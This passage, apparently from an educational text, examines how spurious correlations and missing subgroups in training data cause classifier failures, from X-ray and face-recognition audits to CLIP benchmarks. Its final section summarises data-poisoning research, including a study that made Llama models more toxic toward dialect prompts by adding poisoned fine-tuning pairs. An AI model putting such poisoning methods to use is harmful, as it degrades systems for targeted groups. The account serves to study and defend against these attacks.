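It would be difficult to remove every cue that identifies the hospital. Technicians place a small metal marker in the corner of an X-ray to show left and right, and these markers differed between hospitals. A network could use them to recognise the hospital, but it could also do so without them. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from any one of about 36 regions, on average. Differences in scanners, image processing or file compression may have left traces across the whole picture.

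Training and using a network in a single hospital doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so the scanner was a clue to the diagnosis.

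### COVID-19 images from separate collections

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, X-rays of infected patients were scarce, and many research groups combined a new collection of positive images with an older collection of negative ones. This left out two subgroups: infected patients from the older collection and uninfected patients from the new one. A classifier could label every training image correctly by recognising which collection the image came from. In the drain formula, the cue would be coming from the new collection, which is true of 100% of the positive images and 0% of the negative ones and gives an AUC of 1.

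In 2021, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee investigated whether COVID-19 detectors had learned this shortcut. In an article by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), Janizek called the problem "worst-case confounding" and said it lets a system recognise datasets without learning anything about the disease. The researchers built a network representative of those in dozens of published studies, then trained hundreds of slightly different versions. The networks became less accurate on new datasets, a sign that they relied on features specific to the original collections (Physics World, *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable for clinical use*).

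The danger is greatest for an infected patient whose X-ray resembles the old negative images. The classifier may label that patient negative, which could delay treatment and expose other people to the virus. An ordinary test set would not reveal this error because it would contain no such patients.

### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial systems that classified faces as male or female. Most people in two widely used face benchmarks had lighter skin (79.6% in IJB-A and 86.2% in Adience), so they assembled a more balanced set of faces and compared the results by sex and skin type. Darker-skinned women had the highest error rates, up to 34.7%, while the error rate for lighter-skinned men was at most 0.8%.

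Such a failure could easily go unnoticed on the older benchmarks. In Adience, 13.8% of the faces are darker-skinned. If half of those are women, a 34.7% error rate on these women adds only 2.4 percentage points to the overall error rate.

Missing training images are a plausible cause, since companies may have trained their systems on collections with a similar skew. But a high error rate can't confirm this when the training data is undisclosed. Poor exposure of darker skin, incorrect labels or the network's design could also contribute, and an auditor who sees only the system's answers can't tell which of these is responsible. In the NIH collection, training only on women did not close the gap in collapsed-lung detection, even though a shortage of women had seemed to be the cause.

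To establish the cause, someone would have to retrain the system on more images of darker-skinned women and keep everything else the same. The audit matters even without that experiment, because the errors affect people whatever their cause, and a company that learns of the failure can investigate its own data.

### Police searches for a face

Face recognition is a different task from classifying a face as male or female. A recognition system compares a photograph of an unknown person with a database, gives each stored face a similarity score, and returns the faces that score above a threshold. If the person is not in the database, every face it returns is a false positive.

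A network trained on few photographs of a group's faces could produce more false positives in that group. It may not learn the details that distinguish those faces, and may then give two different people a high similarity score.

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, tested the Cognitec algorithm that UK police used to search custody photographs (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025). It searched for photographs of 401 volunteers in a database of about 180,000 faces. The database had roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women, so an excess of one group could not explain the differences between groups.

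| Group | False positives, threshold 0.8 | False positives, threshold 0.85 | Right person found, threshold 0.8 | Right person found, threshold 0.85 | Right person found, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.0% | 0.0% | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 1.2% | 99.4% | 98.0% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.0% | 98.9% | 95.3% | 83.0% |
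| White women | 0.1% | 0.0% | 98.6% | 96.8% | 92.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 98.8% | 97.0% | 90.5% |

At a threshold of 0.9, the system produced no false positives in any group, but it missed more of the people it should have found. A lower threshold finds more of those people but produces false positives that are spread very unevenly across the groups.

Some of the difference comes from using one threshold for everyone. With a threshold of 0.85 for Asian women, the algorithm had the same results as with 0.8 for white men, with no false positives and 98.8% of the right people found. It seems to separate Asian women's faces about as well as white men's but to give them higher scores, much as the toxicity filter gave higher scores to every sentence with the word "gay". For Black women, none of the tested thresholds produced results as good as those for white men at 0.8, so the algorithm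 also seems to be worse at telling them apart. These comparisons are approximate, because only 60 of the volunteers were Black women.

The laboratory did not examine the training data, so its results can't show whether missing faces caused either problem. Cognitec told Biometric Update that newer versions had "significantly minimized bias" (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). Even if they have, the cause remains unknown unless the company explains what it changed.

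A false positive mainly harms someone whose photograph is already in the database, because that person may become a suspect. The distribution of errors also depends on who appears in the searches. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37% of the top false candidates and white men 4%. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to match police arrests, Black women's share fell to 9% and white men's rose to 29%. An algorithm with a high error rate for one group can therefore produce more errors in another group if police search for that group more often.

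According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police search a database of some 19 million custody images about 25,000 times a month. A trained operator and an investigating officer must check every possible match, which should stop many false positives from going further. The laboratory tested only the algorithm, so its figures don't measure how well those checks work.

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reported that forces complained that a more accurate version of the system gave them fewer potential suspects, then successfully argued for keeping the biased one. The deputy commissioner of the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, said in the office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing that nobody had told the office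 about the bias earlier.

### Newer algorithms and very few errors

The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the algorithm found the right person in every search and returned no false positives when the threshold was within a certain range. Differences between groups appeared only outside that range. At a much stricter threshold, for example, it found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women.

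A perfect result on this test does not guarantee a perfect result in police use. The volunteers' photographs were generally of good quality, while police often search with images from security cameras. The police database is also about a hundred times larger than the one in the test, which gives each search many more chances to find a stranger who looks similar. The test found no false positives in roughly 3,900 searches, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.08%. If the rate grows in proportion to the size of the database, as the laboratory assumes for low rates in its work on live recognition, the upper limit in the full database would be about 8%. The true rate could be far lower, but the test can't rule out a rate that differs between groups.

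The same problem affects tests of live recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) judged the system equitable at a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, but not at 50. At 55, only three volunteers triggered a false alert, one Asian and two Black, even with a watchlist of 180,000 faces. If all volunteers had been equally at risk, there would still have been about a one in seven chance that all three were Asian or Black. Three errors are too few to reveal anything but an extreme difference, so the result is weak evidence of either bias or equal treatment.

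Police use of facial recognition also produces few recorded errors to study. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, reports that ten of the 2,077 live facial recognition alerts by London's Metropolitan Police in 2024–25 were false. Ten errors might be enough to show that a system rarely raises a false alarm, but they are too few to give a reliable error rate for each combination of sex, age and ethnicity.

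## Animals in unusual places and models trained on the web

A few thousand photographs of animals will leave out many combinations of animal and background by chance, and a billion photographs from the web should leave out far fewer. But the larger collection can have the same proportions as the smaller one. If 95% of the cows in both collections stand on grass, the larger one contains a huge number of cows on sand, but grass is still as good a sign of a cow as it was in the smaller one.

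### Learning from captions

CLIP learns from images and captions collected from the web. It has two networks, one that turns images into embeddings and one that does the same for text. Training makes each image's embedding more similar to its own caption's embedding and less similar to those of other captions.

To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for each possible label, such as "A photo of an ostrich", and CLIP returns the label whose caption fits best:

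$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{k} \, \cos\left(g_I(x),\, g_T(t_k)\right),$$

where $g_I$ and $g_T$ are the image and text networks, $x$ is the photograph and $t_k$ is the caption for label $k$. This is zero-shot classification, because the user supplies no labelled examples of the task.

Nothing in this procedure separates an animal from its surroundings. If captions about polar bears usually come with pictures of snow, snow also makes a picture more similar to the caption "A photo of a polar bear". Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, prove a version of this for a simplified CLIP with linear networks, one core feature and one spurious feature. The core feature has strength 1 and noise $\sigma_c$, and the spurious one has strength $\mu$ and noise $\sigma_s$. If the background almost always matches the label in a large training set, the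 error rate on mismatched pictures is at least about

$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\sigma_c^2 + 2 - 2\mu}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma_c^2)^2\sigma_c^2 + (2\mu-1)^2\sigma_s^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ again converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. With $\mu = 2$, $\sigma_c = 1$ and $\sigma_s = 0.5$, the simplified CLIP gets at least 66% of the mismatched pictures wrong, and a companion formula gives at least 98% accuracy on the matching ones. The proof assumes that the background is both stronger and less noisy than the animal.

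The researchers also fine-tuned real CLIP models on nine kinds of object, each with its own background colour in 80% of the training pictures. When the colours changed, models fine-tuned on captions did no better than models fine-tuned on plain labels, even when the captions named the background colour.

### Polar bears on grass

Wang and colleagues built CounterAnimal to look for this failure in natural photographs. They took 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a website where people record wildlife, removed unclear ones, and labelled the backgrounds by hand, for example as "snow", "water" or "road". They then ran one CLIP model on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, the photographs with the background where the model was most accurate became the "easy" group,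 and those with the background where it was least accurate became the "hard" group. This left 45 animals, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

That model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. For vultures, accuracy was 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees.

The researchers chose the two groups, easy and hard backgrounds, by the model's accuracy, though people often describe them as common and uncommon backgrounds. To check how common the backgrounds were, the researchers searched LAION-5B, a very large collection of captioned web images, and counted backgrounds among the 100 best matches for each animal. Ostriches appeared on the ground in 30 pictures and in water in none. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals in their published counts. For arctic foxes, however, the hard background, grass, was slightly more common than snow.

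The researchers then tested 28 CLIP models and 15 models trained in the standard way on ImageNet. Every model was less accurate on the hard photographs, by 6.6 to 30.2 points for the CLIP models and 7.7 to 20.3 points for the ImageNet models. In this selection, B, L and bigG are model sizes, from smallest to largest.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used to choose the photographs) | LAION400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
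| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DFN2B (strictly filtered) | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp1B (strictly filtered) | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ConvNext-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

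Increasing the training data from about 400 million captioned images to about two billion reduced the drop for the ViT-B/16 model by less than a point. Using a bigger model helped more, and so did filtering the data for quality, for instance by discarding images whose captions fit them badly. Quantity did seem to matter within the filtered DataComp collection, where a ViT-B/16 model trained on a subset of 140 million images had a drop of 21.7 points, compared with 16.1 for one trained on the full set. But the model trained on the subset also had a much shorter training run.

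A smaller drop can mean only that a model makes fewer mistakes of every kind. For every model in the table, including the larger CLIP models, the error rate on hard photographs is 1.7 to 2 times the rate on easy ones. Larger models therefore made fewer errors on both groups, but unusual backgrounds still multiplied their error rate by nearly as much as they did for smaller models. Wang and colleagues are more optimistic. They compared each model's accuracy on hard photographs with the accuracy expected from its score on easy ones, and still found a benefit from larger models and better data.

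### Whose mistakes chose the photographs

Most surprisingly, ImageNet models did better than many CLIP models trained on far more images. ImageNet models had one clear advantage, since the 1,000 possible answers were the categories they had learned. The way the photographs were chosen also put CLIP at a disadvantage. If researchers pick the backgrounds on which one model does worst, they include some where that model is particularly weak and some where it did badly by chance.

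Wang and colleagues tested this themselves by rebuilding the dataset with the mistakes of an ImageNet model, ResNet-50, in place of CLIP's.

| Model | Drop, photographs chosen with CLIP | Drop, photographs chosen with ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION400M | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, LAION2B | 20.0 | 16.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION2B | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 15.4 | 27.7 |
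| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| ConvNext-L, ImageNet | 7.7 | 12.7 |

On average, the ImageNet models in the table had a much smaller drop than the CLIP models on the first set of photographs and a slightly larger one on the second. ResNet-50 went from the fourth-largest drop to the largest, but ConvNext-L had the smallest on both sets. The two models whose errors were used to choose the photographs each dropped over ten points more on their own set than on the other. The researchers take this as evidence that CLIP and ImageNet models learn different spurious features, and that CLIP therefore needs its own test. That is reasonable, but it also means that CounterAnimal can't show which kind of model is more robust in general. Among nine animals for which the researchers list both versions, the easiest background was the same for both of these models in eight cases, and the hardest in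 only two.

### How much of the drop comes from the background?

A photograph of a vulture in a tree may be harder to classify than one of a vulture in the sky for reasons other than the unusual background. Branches may hide part of the bird, or it may be perched instead of flying. To test whether the background was responsible, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, used a segmentation model to outline the objects, replaced everything else with grey, and cropped the picture to the animal. The gap between easy and hard photographs for a CLIP model fell from 15.0 points to 8.5, which suggests that the background did not cause the whole gap.

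By this measure, the background accounts for a little over two fifths of the gap. In a second test, with a version of CLIP that also receives the outline, the gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This is weaker evidence because that model still receives the background and may use it.

In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) attribute even less of the gap to backgrounds. Their method groups similar patches of a picture, blocks each group in turn, and measures how much the similarity between picture and caption falls. A mistake counts as background-driven if the patches that mattered most lie outside the animal. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but only 6.2% and 7.3% of those mistakes were background-driven. Background-driven mistakes therefore occurred on about 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones, which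 would explain only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. Most of the other mistakes confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

The estimate of 1.4 points is probably too low. When two animals look alike, the background can make the classifier choose the wrong one even though most of the evidence still comes from the animal, and this method would attribute that error to the animal. Removing the background does capture such cases, which may be why Rubinstein and colleagues found a larger effect, although they also tested a larger CLIP model.

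A cleaner test keeps the animal and changes only its surroundings. To build COVAR, Agarwal and colleagues took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 categories and used an image editor to place every object in 20 settings. CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points, though it barely changed for some categories and fell by more than 50 points for others. In the supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, 2026), people rated the edited pictures an average of 4.86 out of 5 for keeping the object intact, so damage to the objects is unlikely to explain much of the fall. But some settings, such as kitchens and railway tracks, would be strange places to find the object, so the average fall is a poor guide to how often CLIP fails in everyday use. CLIP also did worse with unusual backgrounds on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto pictures of land or water. *Perceptual Grouping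 in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that it recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land.

CLIP relies on backgrounds, but less than its drop in accuracy on CounterAnimal suggests. Researchers still use the dataset. *SwordBench* (2026), for example, trains models on CounterAnimal's easy photographs and tests them on its hard ones, so a low test score partly reflects photographs that are hard for reasons other than their backgrounds.

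### Umbrellas in the sunshine

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures in words, so they can use many shortcuts besides backgrounds. For example, a model may answer that it is raining when a picture shows a person with an umbrella on a sunny day. Since nobody can list every such pairing in advance, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started from models' mistakes and worked back to the cause in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*.

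The SpuriVerse benchmark started from 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from existing tests, of which GPT-4o got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o then picked out 1,717 of these mistakes that might come from a spurious correlation, and human reviewers accepted 194. For each of these, an image generator made ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. A case stayed in only if the feature lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max by at least 30 points. SpuriVerse contains the original question and the ten misleading pictures for each of the 124 remaining cases.

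The researchers tested 15 models. The last column gives accuracy on questions drawn at random from the same sources.

| Model | Original 124 questions | Generated misleading pictures | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2% | 34.6% | 80.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
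| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

Every model did worse than random guessing on the original questions. GPT-4o's score means little, because the researchers chose questions it had got wrong. The other models' scores are more informative, because a model that simply couldn't tell what the pictures showed would score close to chance. Scores well below chance suggest that models from different companies tend to choose the same wrong answers.

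These scores do not measure how common such errors are. The 124 cases make up about 1% of GPT-4o's mistakes and 0.2% of all questions. The true share is probably higher, because a case had to pass several strict checks to be counted. Still, most of GPT-4o's mistakes may have had other causes. The newest models in the comparison, o3 and o4-mini, date from 2025, and later models may do better.

Asking the models to reason step by step helped only a little. A prompt that warned them about misleading features and asked them to identify these before answering raised GPT-4o's score on the original questions from 16.1% to 41.9%, still barely above chance, and lowered its score on ordinary questions by about two points.

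Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. The researchers fine-tuned two models on some of the shortcuts and tested them on others to see whether the improvement carried over.

| Fine-tuned on | Unseen shortcuts, Llama 3.2 11B | Unseen shortcuts, Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Ordinary questions, Llama 3.2 11B | Ordinary questions, Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6% | 35.2% | 73.4% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 34.4% | 71.2% | 79.8% |
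| Original shortcut questions | 59.2% | 45.6% | 66.5% | 81.4% |
| Generated misleading pictures | 80.0% | 78.4% | 56.8% | 67.2% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.8% | 64.7% | 74.5% |

With the generated pictures, both models roughly doubled their accuracy on unseen shortcuts but lost 14 to 17 points on ordinary questions. Yang, Lee and colleagues suggest that the models learned to use the whole scene but had needed their shortcuts to do well on ordinary questions.

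Another possible explanation for the gain is that the model learned to avoid the answer suggested by the most prominent feature, which is wrong in every misleading picture. This would be a new shortcut, like BERT's rule about passive sentences, and it would fail on ordinary questions, where that answer is usually right. Adding ordinary questions to the training data should discourage such a rule, and it recovered about half of the lost accuracy while keeping most of the gain. Both explanations could be partly true. The test used only about 25 unseen shortcuts, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

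### What a larger collection adds

The best evidence that larger pretraining datasets help comes from comparisons that vary the pretraining data but then train the models on the same tasks. In their 2023 benchmark, Yang and colleagues compared three sources of pretraining data: ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories; ImageNet-21K, which has roughly ten times as many photographs in about 21,000 categories; and SWAG, which uses the hashtags on billions of social media photographs.

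| Change in pretraining data | Average worst-group accuracy, one set of experiments | Average worst-group accuracy, another set |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K to ImageNet-21K | 56.6% to 61.8% | 58.9% to 60.4% |
| ImageNet-21K to SWAG | 59.2% to 63.8% | 62.1% to 65.6% |

The two rows use different network designs, so their ImageNet-21K figures differ. The averages rose every time, but the individual results were less consistent. Of the nine results behind the rise from 56.6% to 61.8%, five went up, three went down and one did not change. Three gains of 15 to 20 points account for the entire increase. The move to SWAG brought more consistent gains, with seven of nine results improving in the first set of experiments. More pretraining data seems to help on average, but a developer can't count on it to help a particular subgroup.

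Models trained on huge collections can do well even without training pictures that closely resemble the test pictures, at least on the kinds of change these tests measure. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested this by removing training pictures that were more similar to the test pictures than ImageNet's were. The retrained models lost little accuracy and still generalised far better than ImageNet models with similar ordinary scores.

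CLIP also has weaknesses that an ordinary classifier lacks. *From What to How* (2025) found more than 220 cases in which parts of a CLIP model responded to the wrong thing. Some were spurious correlations, to which CLIP was less prone than linear classifiers. CLIP did considerably worse in cases that came from language, such as the label "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine, or from words printed in the picture. Larger CLIP models did better throughout.

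### What filters take out

Developers rarely train on everything they collect from the web. They filter out text and images they consider offensive or of poor quality, and a filter can make a rare subgroup rarer. Suppose subgroup $g$ has a share $\pi_g$ of the raw data and the filter keeps a fraction $k_g$ of it. Its share of the filtered data is then

$$\pi_g' = \frac{\pi_g k_g}{\sum_h \pi_h k_h}.$$

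If every $k$ is the same, the shares do not change. But if pages about a group make up 1% of the collection, and a filter keeps only 50% of them and 90% of all other pages, their share falls to 0.56%.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) found this kind of imbalance in C4, a collection of web text for training language models. C4's developers had filtered a snapshot of the web partly with a blocklist, which excluded pages containing certain words. The blocklist disproportionately removed text from and about minorities.

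A blocklist doesn't account for context, so it discards harmless uses of a word along with offensive ones. If it includes words that minorities use about themselves, it removes the kind of harmless example that was missing from the training data for the Wikipedia comment toxicity filter.

Developers often filter captioned images with CLIP, keeping the pairs whose image and caption it scores as similar. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) audited this method on CommonPool, the unfiltered web collection of the DataComp project. The filter was more likely to exclude data relating to LGBTQ+ identity and to non-Western regions. It also removed data about some already under-represented groups at higher rates than data about over-represented ones, which widened the existing gaps.

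This may happen because CLIP gives lower scores to kinds of images and captions that were rare in its own training data. Every model trained on the data it selects would then have the same gaps. Adding more web pages would not close them, because the filter would reject the same kinds of examples.

Yet CLIP models trained on strictly filtered data, including DataComp's, were among the most accurate on CounterAnimal. The two findings are compatible because CounterAnimal contains only animals. A filter that discards badly captioned pictures can help a model recognize polar bears on grass and still remove many pictures of people from particular regions. Developers who choose a filter by its effect on animal photographs, or on average accuracy, would not notice this loss. To detect it, they would have to count the pictures the filter removes from each group and test the resulting model on each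 group separately.

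## Records removed by attackers or by request

A web filter can remove a subgroup's examples by accident, but people can also remove them deliberately. An attacker might delete examples to make a classifier fail, and an ordinary person might ask a company to delete their personal data. In both cases, every remaining training record can be genuine.

In security research, poisoning means deliberate tampering with training data. Attackers usually add or alter records, so many defences look for records that seem wrong, such as a photograph with the wrong label. If an attacker only removes records, these defences have no such records to find.

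Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, list removing training data as one way to poison a language model. Removal usually requires an insider or someone else who can influence how the data is collected. In their hypothetical example, a participant in a project to build a legal language model withholds every document about one statute, so that the model handles questions about that statute badly. They did not test this.

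### Making one example fail

Barash, Farchi and colleagues (2021) tested removal attacks in *Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks*. Their attacker can see the training set and delete records from it, but can't add or alter any. The attacker tries to make the classifier give a chosen wrong answer on one particular example, without changing that example. The attacker may delete at most $\sqrt{n}$ of the $n$ training examples, which is 5% of a set of 400 but 0.1% of a set of a million.

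In some experiments the attacker knew the classifier's exact settings, and in others they knew at most its general type. The table gives the range of success rates across kinds of classifier.

| Training data | Most records deleted | Success, settings known | Success, settings unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 synthetic points | 20 | 58% to 99% | 17% to 90% |
| 400 images of two handwritten digits | 20 | 82% to 100% | 15% to 80% |
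| Up to 50,000 film reviews | 223 | 80% | – |
| 2,500 small photographs in ten classes | 50 | – | 14% to 25% |

When the attacker knew the settings, the attack usually succeeded at least 80% of the time, but the table omits weaker combinations of attack and classifier. The attack mostly failed on the photographs, which are the most realistic test of an outsider's chances, although earlier poisoning attacks had averaged only 8.5% success on two of the same three networks.

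Barash and colleagues describe the change in overall accuracy as negligible in every experiment, but their main text gives no figures for it. They also prove that, for an idealised learner, removing every record from one region of the data can raise the overall error by at most that region's share of the population.

Because the attack targets a single example, even a test set with balanced subgroups would probably not reveal it. Worst-group accuracy averages over many examples, so one more mistake barely changes it. The results don't show that so few deletions could make a whole subgroup fail.

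Other deletion experiments suggest that an attacker who can delete only as many examples as the square root of the training set's size could sometimes remove a rare subgroup. Waterbirds has 4,795 training pictures, so the limit is about 69, enough to delete all 56 pictures of a waterbird on land. When Mahajan and colleagues removed a rare subgroup from Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst subgroup fell by 24 points. The 228 counterexamples that Tu and colleagues deleted from QQP were also well within that dataset's limit of about 630. But the celebrity portraits include 1,387 blond men, more than three times that dataset's limit of 403, so even a rare subgroup can be too large to delete.

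### Deleting some records and copying others

Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, studied an attacker who can also duplicate genuine records. They attacked Bayesian models, which represent what they have learned as probabilities for the possible values of their parameters $\theta$. Such a model starts from a prior, $\pi(\theta)$, which expresses what the analyst assumed before seeing the data, and each record $X_i$ then adjusts those probabilities. The attacker knows the model and all the data, and gives each record a whole-number weight $w_i$:

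$$\pi_w(\theta \mid X) \propto \pi(\theta) \prod_i \pi(X_i \mid \theta)^{w_i}.$$

A weight of 0 deletes the record, 1 leaves it alone and 2 counts it twice.

One of the models was a spam filter trained on 979 text messages. It used the presence or absence of 48 common words and classified 86% of test messages correctly. The word "your" appeared in 191 training messages and counted as evidence of spam. The estimated probability that its weight was negative, which would make the word evidence of a harmless message, was 0.6%. Making 25 deletions and duplications raised that probability to above 90%. For "send", which appeared in 51 messages, ten changes raised it from 19% to above 90%.

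These figures describe the weights of two words, not the number of spam messages that got through. At least 74% of the training messages containing "your" would still have been spam whichever 25 changes the attacker made, so the filter could still have caught many of them through their other words.

In another experiment, the model estimated how microcredit affected the profits of 16,560 Mexican businesses. The original estimate was slightly negative, but too uncertain to show whether microcredit raised or lowered profits. Changing 20 records, or 0.12% of the data, made the estimate positive, with a 95% interval that just excluded zero.

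Both attacks could use duplicates, so their results don't show what deletion alone can do. Developers could remove duplicates as a defence, but they would also lose some genuine records. Carreau and colleagues say their method also works with deletions alone, which they consider far harder to detect.

A strong prior gave some protection in a model of house prices. With weak priors, 30 changes to a dataset of 404 records reduced the estimated effect of an extra room from about 3.2 to less than 0.8, but with a strong prior the estimate fell only to between 1.4 and 1.6. That prior was centred on 3.0, close to the original estimate. A strong prior centred on the wrong value would cause errors even without an attack.

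### Adding records to harm a subgroup

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied an attacker who wants a classifier to fail on a whole subgroup but can only add records. This attacker can't see the training data or the model's parameters, but has similar data and usually knows the model's design. Someone who publishes mislabelled examples where a developer will collect them could be in this position, so the attack needs much less access than removing records does.

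The researchers measured how much the error rate rose in the targeted subgroup and in the rest of the data. The table shows results for large pretrained networks when the attacker added about as many records as the subgroup already had. The results are averages over the five subgroups whose error rates rose most, so the rise for a typical subgroup would be smaller.

| Data | Training records | Records added | Rise in error, targeted subgroup | Rise in error, everything else |
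|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 25,000 | 181 | 61.6 points | 1.3 points |
| Faces (UTKFace) | 7,000 | 38 | 38.5 points | 2.9 points |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 12,500 | 136 | 12.9 points | 0.5 points |

The attack also worked on subgroups defined by demographic attributes. In a dataset for predicting income, accuracy for Black women who had graduated from high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7% when the attacker added twice as many records as the subgroup had.

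Abbas and colleagues later did something similar to small Llama language models by adding prompts in African American Vernacular English, paired with toxic answers, to the fine-tuning data. Even when these pairs made up about 1% of the data, one model's answers to prompts in that dialect became markedly more toxic, while its answers to the same prompts in Standard American English changed comparatively little.

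Jagielski and colleagues found that existing defences worked inconsistently. TRIM, which discards the records that a model fits worst, eliminated a 48-point rise in error for one subgroup of faces, but for another subgroup the rise was 26 points with TRIM and 24 without it. A second tool found every record added in one attack on the face data, but it also discarded a quarter of the training set, and the rise in error shrank only from 22 points to 19.

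These tools are meant to detect false records, and an omission attack adds none. TRIM might make the damage from such an attack worse, because it discards the records a model fits worst, and those often include the few remaining examples of a rare subgroup. Jagielski and colleagues built a synthetic example in which TRIM discarded genuine records and kept the ones the attacker had added.

The evidence for removal attacks comes from laboratories. Neither Barash and colleagues nor Carreau and colleagues report an attack on a system in use, and Abbas and colleagues give only the legal example. This lack of reports is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because a successful one would leave no false records in the data and would hardly change an ordinary test score.

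### When people ask for deletion

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act give people the right to request deletion of their personal data. If a model was trained on that data, the developer can retrain it on what remains, which takes a lot of computation for a large model, or edit the model to approximate the result of retraining. Researchers call both approaches machine unlearning.

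Tests of unlearning often delete records at random, which leaves each subgroup's share roughly unchanged, but real requests are probably not random. *Group-robust Machine Unlearning* (De Min, Roy et al., 2025) cites research finding that wealthier and more highly educated people are more likely to ask for their data to be removed. If members of one subgroup ask more often than others, the model has fewer examples to learn from for the members who stay. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) and *Fair Machine Unlearning* (2023) had already simulated requests from only one group.

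De Min and colleagues tested this with a classifier for blond hair in the celebrity portraits. They deleted increasing proportions of the smallest subgroup, blond men, and the largest, women who were not blond. At the highest deletion level, blond men fell from 0.8% of the training data to 0.1%, and accuracy on them dropped by about 20%. Reducing women who were not blond from 44% to 7% affected accuracy only mildly.

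The number of records left in each subgroup helps explain the difference. If the training set was the usual one, about 140 blond men remained, compared with roughly 7,000 non-blond women. But the researchers deleted records from both subgroups together, and removing most of the non-blond women also makes being a woman a stronger sign of blond hair. That stronger shortcut may have caused part of the drop for blond men.

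To limit the damage, the researchers retrained the model with the remaining members of each depleted subgroup appearing more often. If $n_g$ is the number of records in subgroup $g$ before deletion and $n'_g$ the number afterwards, each remaining record gets the weight

$$\alpha_g = \frac{n_g}{n'_g}.$$

If 15 of the 25 photographs of cows on sand are removed from the original 1,000, each of the remaining ten gets a weight of 2.5, which restores the subgroup to 2.5% of the total training weight. If all 25 are removed, the formula divides by zero, and no weight can restore the subgroup.

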